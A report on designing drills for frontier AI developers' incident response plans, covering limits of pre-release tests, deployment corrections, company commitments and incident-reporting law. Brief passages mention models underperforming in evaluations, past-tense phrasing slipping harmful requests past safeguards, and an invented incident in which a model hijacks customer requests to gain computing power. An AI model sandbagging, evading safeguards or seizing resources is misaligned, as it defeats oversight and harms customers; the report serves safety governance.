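# Drills that test a frontier AI developer's incident response plan

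## Response plans, new risk evidence and the purpose of a drill

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Sometimes a developer learns after release that a model is more dangerous than those tests suggested. An incident response plan is the developer's written procedure for that situation, and it sets out whom to tell, who decides what to do, and how to restrict or withdraw a model already in use.

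A drill is a rehearsal of the incident response plan against an invented scenario. It can range from a conversation around a table to the shutdown of a real system. One reason to hold drills is that the tests are limited.

### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

A test measures a model in one set-up, with particular instructions and tools and a fixed amount of computing time. Customers and attackers will use other set-ups, and the model will perform better in some of those than it did in the test.

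*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a finished model. These include better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that breaks a task into steps and feeds the results back. To compare the techniques, the review estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and a few matched more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning, a round of further training for a particular purpose, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review is from 2023 and ran no experiments, so the exact multiples deserve little weight today. The more important finding is that somebody with a small budget can improve a model by an amount that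 would have cost its developer a great deal to achieve through more training.

Computing time has a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, let models work for much longer than published tests usually allow. They measured the work in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though that figure rests on twelve problems and varies widely between models. On a medical benchmark and one of the software benchmarks, the same increase added only about 0.3 points. But on 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens,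 so a low score in a short test may only mean that the test stopped too early.

Sometimes people find a better way of working with the same model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two medical trials that used the same written cases and the same scoring. In the earlier trial, physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 2 points above physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. In the later one, the physician and the AI assessed each case separately and the AI then wrote a synthesis. Accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. A study of how much a model helps would-be poisoners also tries only one or two ways of working with it, so it may miss a more effective one.

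*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes the behaviour of a deployed system, B, as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), S is the scaffolding, including prompts and tools, and C is the context, meaning the users, the task and the oversight. Testers choose one S and one C. After release, other people choose S and C, and M changes whenever the developer updates the model or lets customers fine-tune it.

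The tests themselves can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review for policymakers, describes experiments in which models underperformed during evaluation, and others in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past the safeguards. Test teams can miss such phrasings because they can't try every one.

Testing before release is still useful, but it is one layer of protection among several, as Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They illustrate this with a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent detonation. A response plan is a late layer of this kind and matters only when the earlier ones have failed.

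### What new risk evidence looks like

Risk evidence is any new finding that changes the estimate of how dangerous a model is. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists where developers should look for it. Several examples below come from the report's invented incidents.

- Repeat test: staff rerun a pathogen-design test on an updated model, and the score now passes a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.
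- Monitoring alert: an automatic filter catches an answer that resembles malware or a viral genome.
- Signal from inside the model: a detector picks up abnormal computation before the model has produced any output (the techniques for this were still young in 2023).
- Outside research: an academic sends the developer a prompt that defeats its safeguards.
- Threat intelligence: a government agency warns that a hacking group is using the model in a current campaign.
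- Customer complaints: the share of answers that users mark as unsatisfactory jumps within an hour.
- Press report: journalists reveal that a political group has used agents built on the model to destabilise a small country's government.
- Change elsewhere: the weights of a rival's model leak, and attackers use the leaked model to write prompts that break through this developer's filters.

Of these, the repeat test is the easiest to handle, because it comes on a date that the developer chose and gives a number to compare with a threshold. Most of the others are less clear. A news story may bring public pressure but almost no technical detail, and a jump in complaints might be caused by a broken server. The plan has to specify who must decide, quickly and on partial information, whether the finding is real and how much it matters.

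### The 2023 response framework

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four-stage framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on computer security incidents.

Preparation comes first and is described at the greatest length. The developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, then sets triggers, the findings that will start a response. One example is demonstrable evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then hold an emergency meeting and decide to keep the current model for safety-critical customers only, moving everyone else back to the previous generation. The developer also writes the plan and names the response team, which should include lawyers and communications staff as well as engineers. It agrees with customers in sensitive fields on whether they will fall back on an older model,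 ordinary software or people if the model becomes unavailable.

During monitoring and analysis, staff gather evidence and decide whether each alert is a real incident, a false alarm, or a harmless event such as an authorised security test. If the triggers are set too low, staff learn to ignore the alerts. Staff escalate real incidents, for example from an analyst to the head of the security operations centre (the team that watches the company's systems, typically around the clock) and then to the chief information security officer.

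Execution starts once staff have confirmed a serious risk. They alert government and industry contacts, judge the severity, and then begin containment and remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading, which may only require disabling one account. Remediation removes the cause, which may mean retraining the model and can take far longer. Remediation still matters when containment has failed. If a pathogen design is already circulating, nobody can get it back, but the developer can prevent the next one.

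The last stage is recovery and follow-up. Staff decide whether the model can return to service, preferably after outside experts have tested the fix, and tell customers what happened. They also review why the original risk assessment missed the problem and use the findings to improve preparation.

O'Brien and colleagues call the actions available during execution "deployment corrections," meaning changes to a released model's availability or abilities that reduce risk. They sort these corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine.

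| Group | What the developer does | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocks particular users, or admits only an approved list | Disable the account of someone seeking pathogen designs |
| Frequency limits | Caps prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Cut prompts per hour after people build harmful agents on the model |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in, ends fine-tuning, limits autonomy | Block outputs that look like malware |
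| Use-case restrictions | Bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions, cuts off tools | Stop the model from browsing the web |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts its power, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | Remove all access when attackers break filters faster than staff can repair them |

The gradation matters because a developer with no option short of shutdown would be tempted to wait. Shutdown breaks every product that customers have built on the model, and some of those customers may leave for a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more over a model that is deeply integrated into other people's software. Rollback, which means replacing the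 model with an earlier version, may be less disruptive than shutdown, but it only helps if the earlier version lacks the same flaw.

One of their invented incidents shows how the stages work under pressure. Shortly after 1 a.m., a model starts giving customers answers that have nothing to do with their questions. When complaints pass a preset limit, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that something is hijacking customers' requests, but can't tell what. The chief executive and the security chief are asleep. The team's leader consults the playbook, decides the risk justifies a full shutdown without further authorisation, and goes ahead. The team later discovers that the model itself had been taking over the requests to gain computing power.

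This works because the playbook gives the team leader that authority, but O'Brien and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how a real company should divide it. They set out considerations instead: automatic action where people would be too slow, human judgment where the triggers have gaps, and perhaps a right for several people to stop the system, like the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. This is the framework's biggest omission, though probably an unavoidable one in a general document. The field has not filled in the rest since then. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still finds that existing incident response models don't fit the particular risks of frontier AI, and asks for playbooks validated in operation.

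### Models that nobody can recall

Every correction in the table depends on the developer, or a partner bound by its decisions, controlling the computers that run the model. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can take their copies down, which stops casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a developer cannot roll back every copy of such a model or guarantee that users will install a safer version. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards through further training.

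O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because a developer can't effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public. A summary of the framework in Tech Policy Press (2024) is slightly softer, leaving "minimal or non-existent" room for the framework's tools. A developer of open models can still rehearse warning the authorities and asking hosts to remove files. But it can't usefully rehearse withdrawal, so preventing harm depends almost entirely on the decision whether to publish. Any other developer would be in much the same position if its weights were stolen.

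### What a drill tests

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, people attack the model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. A drill tests the organisation. Its scenario can state that the model has a dangerous ability, and the drill then checks whether the right people find out, whether anyone makes a decision, and whether the restriction takes effect.

An evaluation might measure the share of hacking tasks that a model completes, whereas the programme proposed in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would measure how long staff take to sort and prioritise an alert, the uptake of countermeasures, how long an intruder stays in the system, and the quality of the company's disclosures. A developer with an excellent evaluation team could still do very badly on all of these.

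The word "exercise" can refer to a drill or to work that rehearses no response. That programme consists of "red-team/blue-team exercises", in which one group attacks and another defends, so red-teaming can supply the attack in a drill. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) records that Meta's safety policy includes "threat modelling exercises", which identify possible risks before release but do not rehearse a response. When a company reports an "exercise", it is useful to find out whether its staff had to respond to anything.

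### Training people and finding faults

A drill can train people to carry out the plan, and it can find faults in the plan. Developers tend not to distinguish these aims in their promises. For example, in the version of its policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded, Anthropic undertook to run exercises "to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios", and readiness could mean either. The distinction matters because the two aims call for opposing design choices.

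In a training version of the 5 a.m. shutdown, the organisers announce the date and hand out the playbook a week ahead. When the team leader hesitates over her authority, they pause the exercise, show her the page that grants it and run the scene again. This is good teaching, and she'll probably remember the page. But because the organisers stepped in, the company still doesn't know whether she would have found the page alone, or whether the engineers would have acted on her word while the chief executive was asleep.

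Suppose they set out to find faults instead, so they keep the date secret and give no hints. Twenty minutes in, the team leader calls the company that runs the servers and finds that the emergency number in the plan doesn't work. The drill has already succeeded in its purpose, because it found a fault that somebody can correct in a minute. But it has gone badly as training, since the staff who were due to practise moving hospitals onto a backup system never got their turn and the team leader spent the morning stuck.

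How to judge an action depends on the purpose of the drill. Suppose the plan's phone number for the server company doesn't work, so an engineer calls a friend there to get the servers shut down. A trainer would praise her initiative, but someone testing the plan should record that it failed and that the shutdown depended on a friendship, because she may be on holiday next time. If managers grade the participants, she has a reason not to mention the friend.

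The order of training and testing therefore seems to matter. When untrained staff fail a hard drill, the organisers can't easily tell whether the staff didn't know the plan or the plan was defective. But if staff train on a plan that nobody has tried to break, they may become fluent in a procedure that doesn't work. A company could sensibly start with quick checks of the plan (ring the numbers, confirm who holds which authority), then teach it, and only then run a drill without help. A company that wants to train staff and test the plan in one session could decide in advance at which steps the organisers may step in, and not count a smooth performance at those steps as evidence about the plan.

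## What developers have promised and what the law requires

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to hold drills about once a year, but it withdrew the promise sixteen months later. Anthropic promised to run exercises in 2025, but its main safety policy of February 2026 doesn't include that promise. California and the European Union now have rules on how these companies handle and report incidents, but neither set of rules clearly requires a drill.

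### OpenAI's yearly drills

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, a beta, OpenAI (2023) promised "safety drills" for fast-moving emergencies. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that advises the company's leaders on catastrophic risk, would call for the drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". The Preparedness team, which also ran the tests for dangerous capabilities, would manage the drills.

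The drills were meant to train staff by building what OpenAI called "muscle memory". Staff would also use them to work out what the company's default response to a foreseeable emergency should be, and how to stress-test that response against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

Suppose that on the morning a large customer is launching a product built on a developer's model, staff discover that the model can help design a pathogen. Engineers may need only minutes to restrict it. But the sales director has promised the customer that the model will stay available, and the chief executive is due on stage at the launch. If only engineers attend the drill, they'll restrict the model on schedule, but the drill won't test whether the company would let them do so in a real incident.

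The promise had some weak points. OpenAI could skip a year because annual drills were only a "recommended minimum". Drills also went through OpenAI's ordinary decision process, in which the group's chair made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. So the leaders could turn down a drill of their own decision-making unless the board objected. The board could see the resulting records, and staff could see them with redactions, but OpenAI didn't promise to tell anyone outside the company whether a drill had taken place.

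The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the promise to hold drills. Its change log lists "Deprioritize safety drills" and attributes the change to a move to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming and assessing the company's safeguards. The rest of the document contains no commitment to drills. Staff may have continued to hold them, since "deprioritize" is weaker than "stop".

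There is something to be said for this change. A yearly drill gives a picture of one day, whereas OpenAI was releasing models more often than before and needed checks that could keep up. The second version also suggests several ways to measure how people respond:

- how quickly human monitoring teams detect misuse and act on it, compared with a target time
- how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards)
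- whether red-teamers can get past each stage of oversight and review
- whether the people who receive a monitor's alert understand it and act before significant harm occurs.

OpenAI gave these as examples and did not commit to any of them. If it uses them, it will learn a good deal about the early part of a response, when an analyst sees an alert and blocks an account.

But they don't test the decision to restrict or withdraw a model that many customers depend on. For that decision, the second version keeps the first version's emergency "fast track", in which the Safety Advisory Group handles an urgent report while its chair coordinates an immediate reaction with the company's leaders. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the full board can reverse.

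The fast track needs practice more than most procedures. Members of the group serve one-year terms (the leaders can reappoint them) and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, so a whole group could finish its term without ever using the fast track. A yearly drill would have given each group one attempt. In 2023 the Preparedness team had the right to request the fast track, while the 2025 text has only "we can request" it. An engineer with alarming evidence would need to know who can make the request. Red-teaming the model's safeguards won't answer that, so it seems a poor replacement for drills, even if it's worthwhile in its own right.

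The second version also commits OpenAI to halting further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could also rehearse the decision to halt, which would interrupt expensive work and probably disrupt a release schedule.

These arrangements may change again. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The status of the Preparedness team, which was once meant to manage the drills, is also disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this to TNW and pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry,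 and AI self-improvement who report to a single head. If drills return to the framework, OpenAI will have to decide again who runs them.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* briefly describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan but contains no promise to rehearse it. The framework is a separate document written for regulators, and serves as both the company's published framework under California's law on frontier AI and its public summary for the EU's code of practice.

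OpenAI can learn of an incident from automated monitoring, a worried employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off its own services. Staff then follow the plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is, and which teams to notify. Response teams look for the cause and the extent of the damage, and contain the incident if necessary. Afterwards they work on longer-term repairs and "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". They also check whether the law requires a report.

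This covers much of the four-stage framework by O'Brien and colleagues, except for preparation. OpenAI doesn't publish which findings would trigger a response, which deployment corrections the response teams can use, or which office can order a withdrawal. The internal plan may well contain all of these, but an outsider can't tell whether it does. There are good reasons not to publish some of them, since knowing which alerts the company ignores would help an attacker.

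The document contains no commitment to test the plan. OpenAI does promise to test its security controls through red-teaming, attempted break-ins, scans for weaknesses and outside audits, and it keeps incident responders available around the clock. It also promises to assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months, taking account of changes in the law, model capabilities and industry practice, and of incidents elsewhere in the industry. Because that assessment is a review of a document, it might reveal that a procedure is missing, but probably not that the phone number in an existing procedure is wrong.

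According to the account, OpenAI keeps a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which may also cover some incidents that OpenAI has to report. This possible overlap would be a good starting point for a drill in which a model under test breaks into another company's network. The security team could treat the break-in as a cybersecurity incident and the safety team as an AI safety incident, with different people in charge, or each team could assume that the other is handling it. The company could find out which would happen by running the drill for an afternoon.

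### Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic's promise to run exercises comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), under the heading "Readiness". The company undertook to write internal procedures for three kinds of incident and to rehearse its response:

- pausing training because a model has reached a capability threshold
- responding to a security incident that involves a model's weights
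- responding to severe jailbreaks or other weaknesses in a released model, which could include restricting access in an emergency.

A pause in training, a theft of weights and a jailbreak would make quite different drills. A pause is expensive but may allow days for deliberation. After a theft, the company can't get the copies back, so it can do more good by closing the breach and warning people. Only the jailbreak scenario requires staff to restrict a model that customers are using. The promise doesn't specify whether Anthropic would rehearse all three, and one exercise on stolen weights might have satisfied it.

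In the same version, Anthropic also set out what it would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could immediately provide. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures such as blocking some responses, substituting a less capable model in a particular domain, or making the automatic monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, the company would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. The company expected to need such steps rarely.

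Several of these steps depend on engineering that may not work when it is needed. For example, to switch only biology questions to a weaker model, the system has to recognise those questions and reroute them without breaking customers' software. The policy sets no time limit within which staff must be able to do this, but a live drill would measure how long it takes.

Anthropic set no timetable for the promised exercises and didn't promise to publish the results. Outsiders still had some chance of learning whether it kept its promise. The company planned to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments, but it hadn't decided which commitments the reviewers would check. Employees could also anonymously report breaches of the policy, which would arguably have included going a long time without an exercise.

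Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, rewrote the policy. Its governance section makes seven commitments, on matters such as internal reporting of breaches, employee agreements and outside review of compliance, but none concerns readiness or exercises. The new version also omits the earlier detailed steps for interim measures and withdrawal.

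Anthropic may still hold exercises, and may even still promise them. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the policy to its most central measures and will address further legal requirements, including those of California's law, in separate documents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, includes the same explanation. The promise may have moved to another document, or the exercises may have become an internal routine that nobody thought needed a clause.

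Version 3.0 did change the outside check. The third-party review still covers compliance with the policy's main procedural commitments, but the policy no longer contains a commitment to exercises that reviewers could examine. Anthropic's Risk Reports could provide another check. The company now publishes one every three to six months, describing its safeguards and any noteworthy changes to them, and it has promised to keep its practice in line with those descriptions or report any deviation. If a Risk Report described a programme of drills as a safeguard, Anthropic would have to disclose any noteworthy change to that programme, but the policy does not require the company to describe drills in its Risk Reports.

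### Google DeepMind's response plan

The term "response plan" can also refer more narrowly to a plan for when a model reaches an "alert threshold". *all the labs ai safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's framework that uses the term this way. Under that passage, company bodies review and approve the plan. These may include any or all of three councils named as examples.

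If approval comes only after the alert, staff can't rehearse the approved plan, but they could rehearse getting it approved, which might be more valuable. Because the three councils are joined by "and/or", a drill would first establish whose consent the engineers need and whether that council can meet on a weekend.

### Drills that companies have held

The best public statement that a frontier AI developer holds something like a drill, rather than just promising to, comes from OpenAI and is two sentences long. On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reproduces the report. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios"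 and added that OpenAI doesn't regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

From the wording, these sound like tabletop drills, in which participants talk through their response without operating any real system. The statement gives no dates and doesn't identify the teams or scenarios. It also doesn't specify whether anyone has practised withdrawing a model, or whether the company changed anything as a result. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* both repeat the statement but rely on the same Axios report, so they are not further evidence. Anthropic's silence is compatible with a thorough programme of drills or with none.

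A further difficulty is that most of the Axios report is about political planning rather than incident response. The executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water, followed by a public and political revolt against their companies. According to the text in Ya Libnan, the planning "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". The executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe.

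Planning for the political reaction to an incident starts from the same event as a safety drill but involves different decisions. If criminals used a company's model to shut down a city's water supply, staff in a safety drill would have to trace the accounts involved, decide whether to restrict the model for everybody, and warn other utilities while the attack was still spreading. People planning for the political reaction could assume that this work had already been done, well or badly. They would need to decide who should testify, which bill to support, and how to answer a senator who wants to ban the technology.

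A company needs some preparation of the second kind, and communications staff belong in a safety drill too, because somebody has to tell customers and the authorities what is happening. But a session on Congress doesn't show that anyone can switch off a model. OpenAI's statement answered questions about a story that mixed the two, and it's too general to show which kind the company's exercises were. Companies could easily clear this up, without helping an attacker much, by disclosing the date of each drill, the teams present and the deployment corrections that staff practised.

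### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, but the Act doesn't require them to run drills.

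The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories commit to having adequately resourced processes for handling these tasks and to meeting fixed deadlines. The commitment on serious incidents doesn't require drills. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines, and Meta declined to sign.

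New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Its general deadline for reporting is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
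| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

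Under the EU Code, a developer must also send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is some evidence that the company reads these rules the same way. OpenAI presents it as meeting the baseline requirements of both California's law and the EU Code, and it describes a plan, reviews and reports but doesn't mention drills. A regulator could still take a stricter view.

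The deadlines do give a company a practical reason to rehearse, because they depend on when it knew. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU Code's from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Suppose a monitoring analyst suspects on Monday that criminals used the model against a power company, her manager agrees on Wednesday, and the lawyers accept on Friday that the incident is reportable. If a regulator decides that the company knew on Monday, the two-day deadline passed before the lawyers had finished.

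This is a real concern because OpenAI describes external reporting last and plans to gather the information for it from the investigation and the repairs. It promises to meet the legal deadlines, so staff presumably wouldn't wait for the repairs to finish. But an investigation into a serious cyberattack can easily last longer than two days, and somebody will then have to send a first report that is incomplete and perhaps partly wrong. Lawyers tend to dislike this, and it would be better for them to raise their objections in a drill than during a real incident.

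OpenAI assigns compliance with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the EU Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. One attack could therefore require the two entities to report to different authorities on different schedules, and the same engineers might have to supply the facts to both while trying to stop the attack.

The reporting duties also don't cover some of the risk evidence that should start a response. California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights; death or injury caused by loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If staff repeat a pathogen-design test on a released model and the score passes a capability threshold,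 the company has no incident to report to California, because nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived nobody. The company may still have urgent reasons to restrict the model.

The EU rules work more slowly in this case. According to OpenAI, the company must complete a new risk assessment and then update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies a model's release, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The European authorities would eventually learn of the finding, but whether the company restricts the model in the meantime depends on its own plan.

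The public may learn little from these reports, because they go to officials and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI has been working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly, which it presents as a safeguard that governments don't yet require. Such a policy could also cover faults found in drills, though most companies would be reluctant to publish those.

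Under California's law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI moved its 2023 promise of yearly drills into the Frontier Governance Framework, the state's attorney general could take the company to court for skipping a year. The risk of a lawsuit would make the promise much more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against adding the promise to the framework.

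## Writing the scenario

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US emergency agency's manual for organisers of drills, recommends that organisers first decide what they want to find out and then choose a scenario that will show it. If they start instead by imagining something terrible and asking staff what they would do about it, the drill may never test the weak part of the plan.

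### Choosing the part of the plan in doubt

Howard Foard, who runs drills for clients of the technology company Booz Allen, starts by asking each client why it wants a drill, Hurley reports in the trade publication IT Brew. A good answer is a weakness, such as the lack of a strong plan for communicating in a crisis. Brian Donohue, a security researcher quoted in the same article, thinks most people skip this step and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing to measure afterwards.

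Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) describe the same mistake in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*. They ran 25 tabletop drills for 743 participants, mostly university students. Designers who relied on intuition tended to pick topics they found interesting rather than skills the participants lacked. This is advice from experience, based on questionnaires and instructors' discussions. It doesn't prove the point, but it agrees with what the consultants say.

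Published suggestions for AI drills offer reasonable topics, but the company still has to decide which steps in its response plan it doubts. *AI Security Priorities* proposes scenarios about model theft, hostile inputs and compromised training. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests an insider stealing from a developer's internal agent, and a sudden jump in capability at several companies. A drill about model theft could test whether engineers can cut a network connection, or whether lawyers can send a first report to the EU within five days. Good candidates for testing are steps that nobody has ever used or that have changed since somebody last used them.

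The organisers then turn the doubt into an objective that an observer can check. FEMA's example objective is for a city's staff to issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. A developer's objective might be for someone with authority to decide, within six hours of a credible outside report, whether to restrict the model.

Next they look for evidence that would force staff to use that part of the plan. If the doubt is about who decides when the chief executive is away, the evidence has to be too serious for an on-call engineer to handle alone, but not so overwhelming that anyone would shut the system down without asking.

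### Writing the list of injects

Organisers write the injects into a timed list. In FEMA's format, each entry includes the time, sender, recipient, message, the objective it serves and the expected response. A *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* from Massachusetts has separate boxes for the expected and actual times, which makes delays easy to see afterwards.

Scenario writers can usually cut an entry that serves no objective. The *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that participants given a long, detailed scenario often spend more time analyzing it than working on the objectives. Some injects can still provide information without a task, because staff in a real incident also receive facts that become useful only hours later, or never.

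NIST recommends writing the evaluation criteria before the drill, so that observers know what to record. Another reason is that criteria the participants write afterward will tend to favor what they did, since people can nearly always explain after a drill why their actions were sensible.

The organisers also need to decide what happens if staff don't take the actions expected in the list. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers naturally think in stories, and that a drill that looks good on paper can stall when participants miss a step the designer thought obvious. FEMA's remedy is a contingency inject, a prompt that the organisers hold back unless they need it. If nobody forwards an email from outside researchers, for example, an organiser can telephone an hour later, posing as one of the researchers. Before the call, an observer should record that nobody forwarded the email. If staff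 act earlier than expected, FEMA advises noting the time and letting them carry on.

The list is based on the "ground truth", an account of what is really happening in the invented world. FEMA's table of documents says this goes to all participants, whereas Oregon's template for a *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* includes it in the handbook, which is for the people running and observing the drill. A developer that wants its staff to weigh uncertain evidence will have to follow Oregon and keep the ground truth from them, since they would otherwise know the answer before the drill starts.

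FEMA also tells organisers to mark every message as part of the drill. This is especially important at an AI developer, where a forwarded email about a dangerous model could reach a journalist or lead an engineer to shut down a real system.

### Why the evidence should be ambiguous

According to the Axios report that Ya Libnan reproduced, the private planning at AI companies involves "red-teaming for worst-case scenarios". Worst cases help a company estimate how large a response it might need. But if the scenario opens with a city's power cut off and the company's model plainly to blame, staff don't have to decide whether to believe the evidence. That decision is the hardest step in most real cases, such as when researchers send a claim without their code or a test score is just above the threshold.

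The usual ground rules can make this worse. Secure Community Network's *Exercise Scenario* (2024), a template from a security organisation for Jewish communities in North America, asks participants to assume that the scenario is plausible and that events happen as described. This rule keeps people from spending the drill arguing that the scenario could never happen, but taken literally, it also requires them to believe the researchers. A better rule for a developer would require staff to accept that the email has arrived but leave them free to doubt its contents.

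The drill's rules should be clear. Riecker, in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, argues for removing as much ambiguity as possible, particularly about a drill's objectives and "rules of the game". Staff should know whether they may call real customers or touch the live system. If they hesitate because they are unsure, the organisers learn nothing about how staff handle evidence.

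An outside report of a dangerous new method can be hard to believe even when the company's quick replication appears to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten such reports is correct, and that replication appears to succeed for 80% of correct reports and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 reports, 10 are correct and 8 of those replicate, while 90 are wrong and 18 of those seem to replicate. So after a successful replication, the chance that the report is correct is 8 in 26, or about 31%.

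A 31% chance of a serious danger easily justifies a temporary, minimally disruptive limit, but it might not justify withdrawing a model that hospitals use. Staff therefore have to choose a response while they still think the report is probably wrong. People find this uncomfortable, and a scenario in which catastrophe is certain gives them no practice at it.

*Infinite Potential*, from the US research institute RAND, describes seven two-hour games about AI crises, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as government policymakers. They faced a campaign in which protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart, and they struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time. The players were dealing with a hostile state rather than a test result, and the short format may have added to their difficulty. Still, the games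 provide some evidence that mixed signals make decisions harder, even in an exercise.

If a scenario is so ambiguous that its clues favor no explanation, every response is defensible and the drill measures nothing. Each clue should make an explanation slightly more or less likely, and staff who ask the researchers a good question should get a useful answer. Vykopal and colleagues also want a facilitator in the room who can bring out disagreement and slow down a group that agrees too soon.

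### When the right answer is to do nothing

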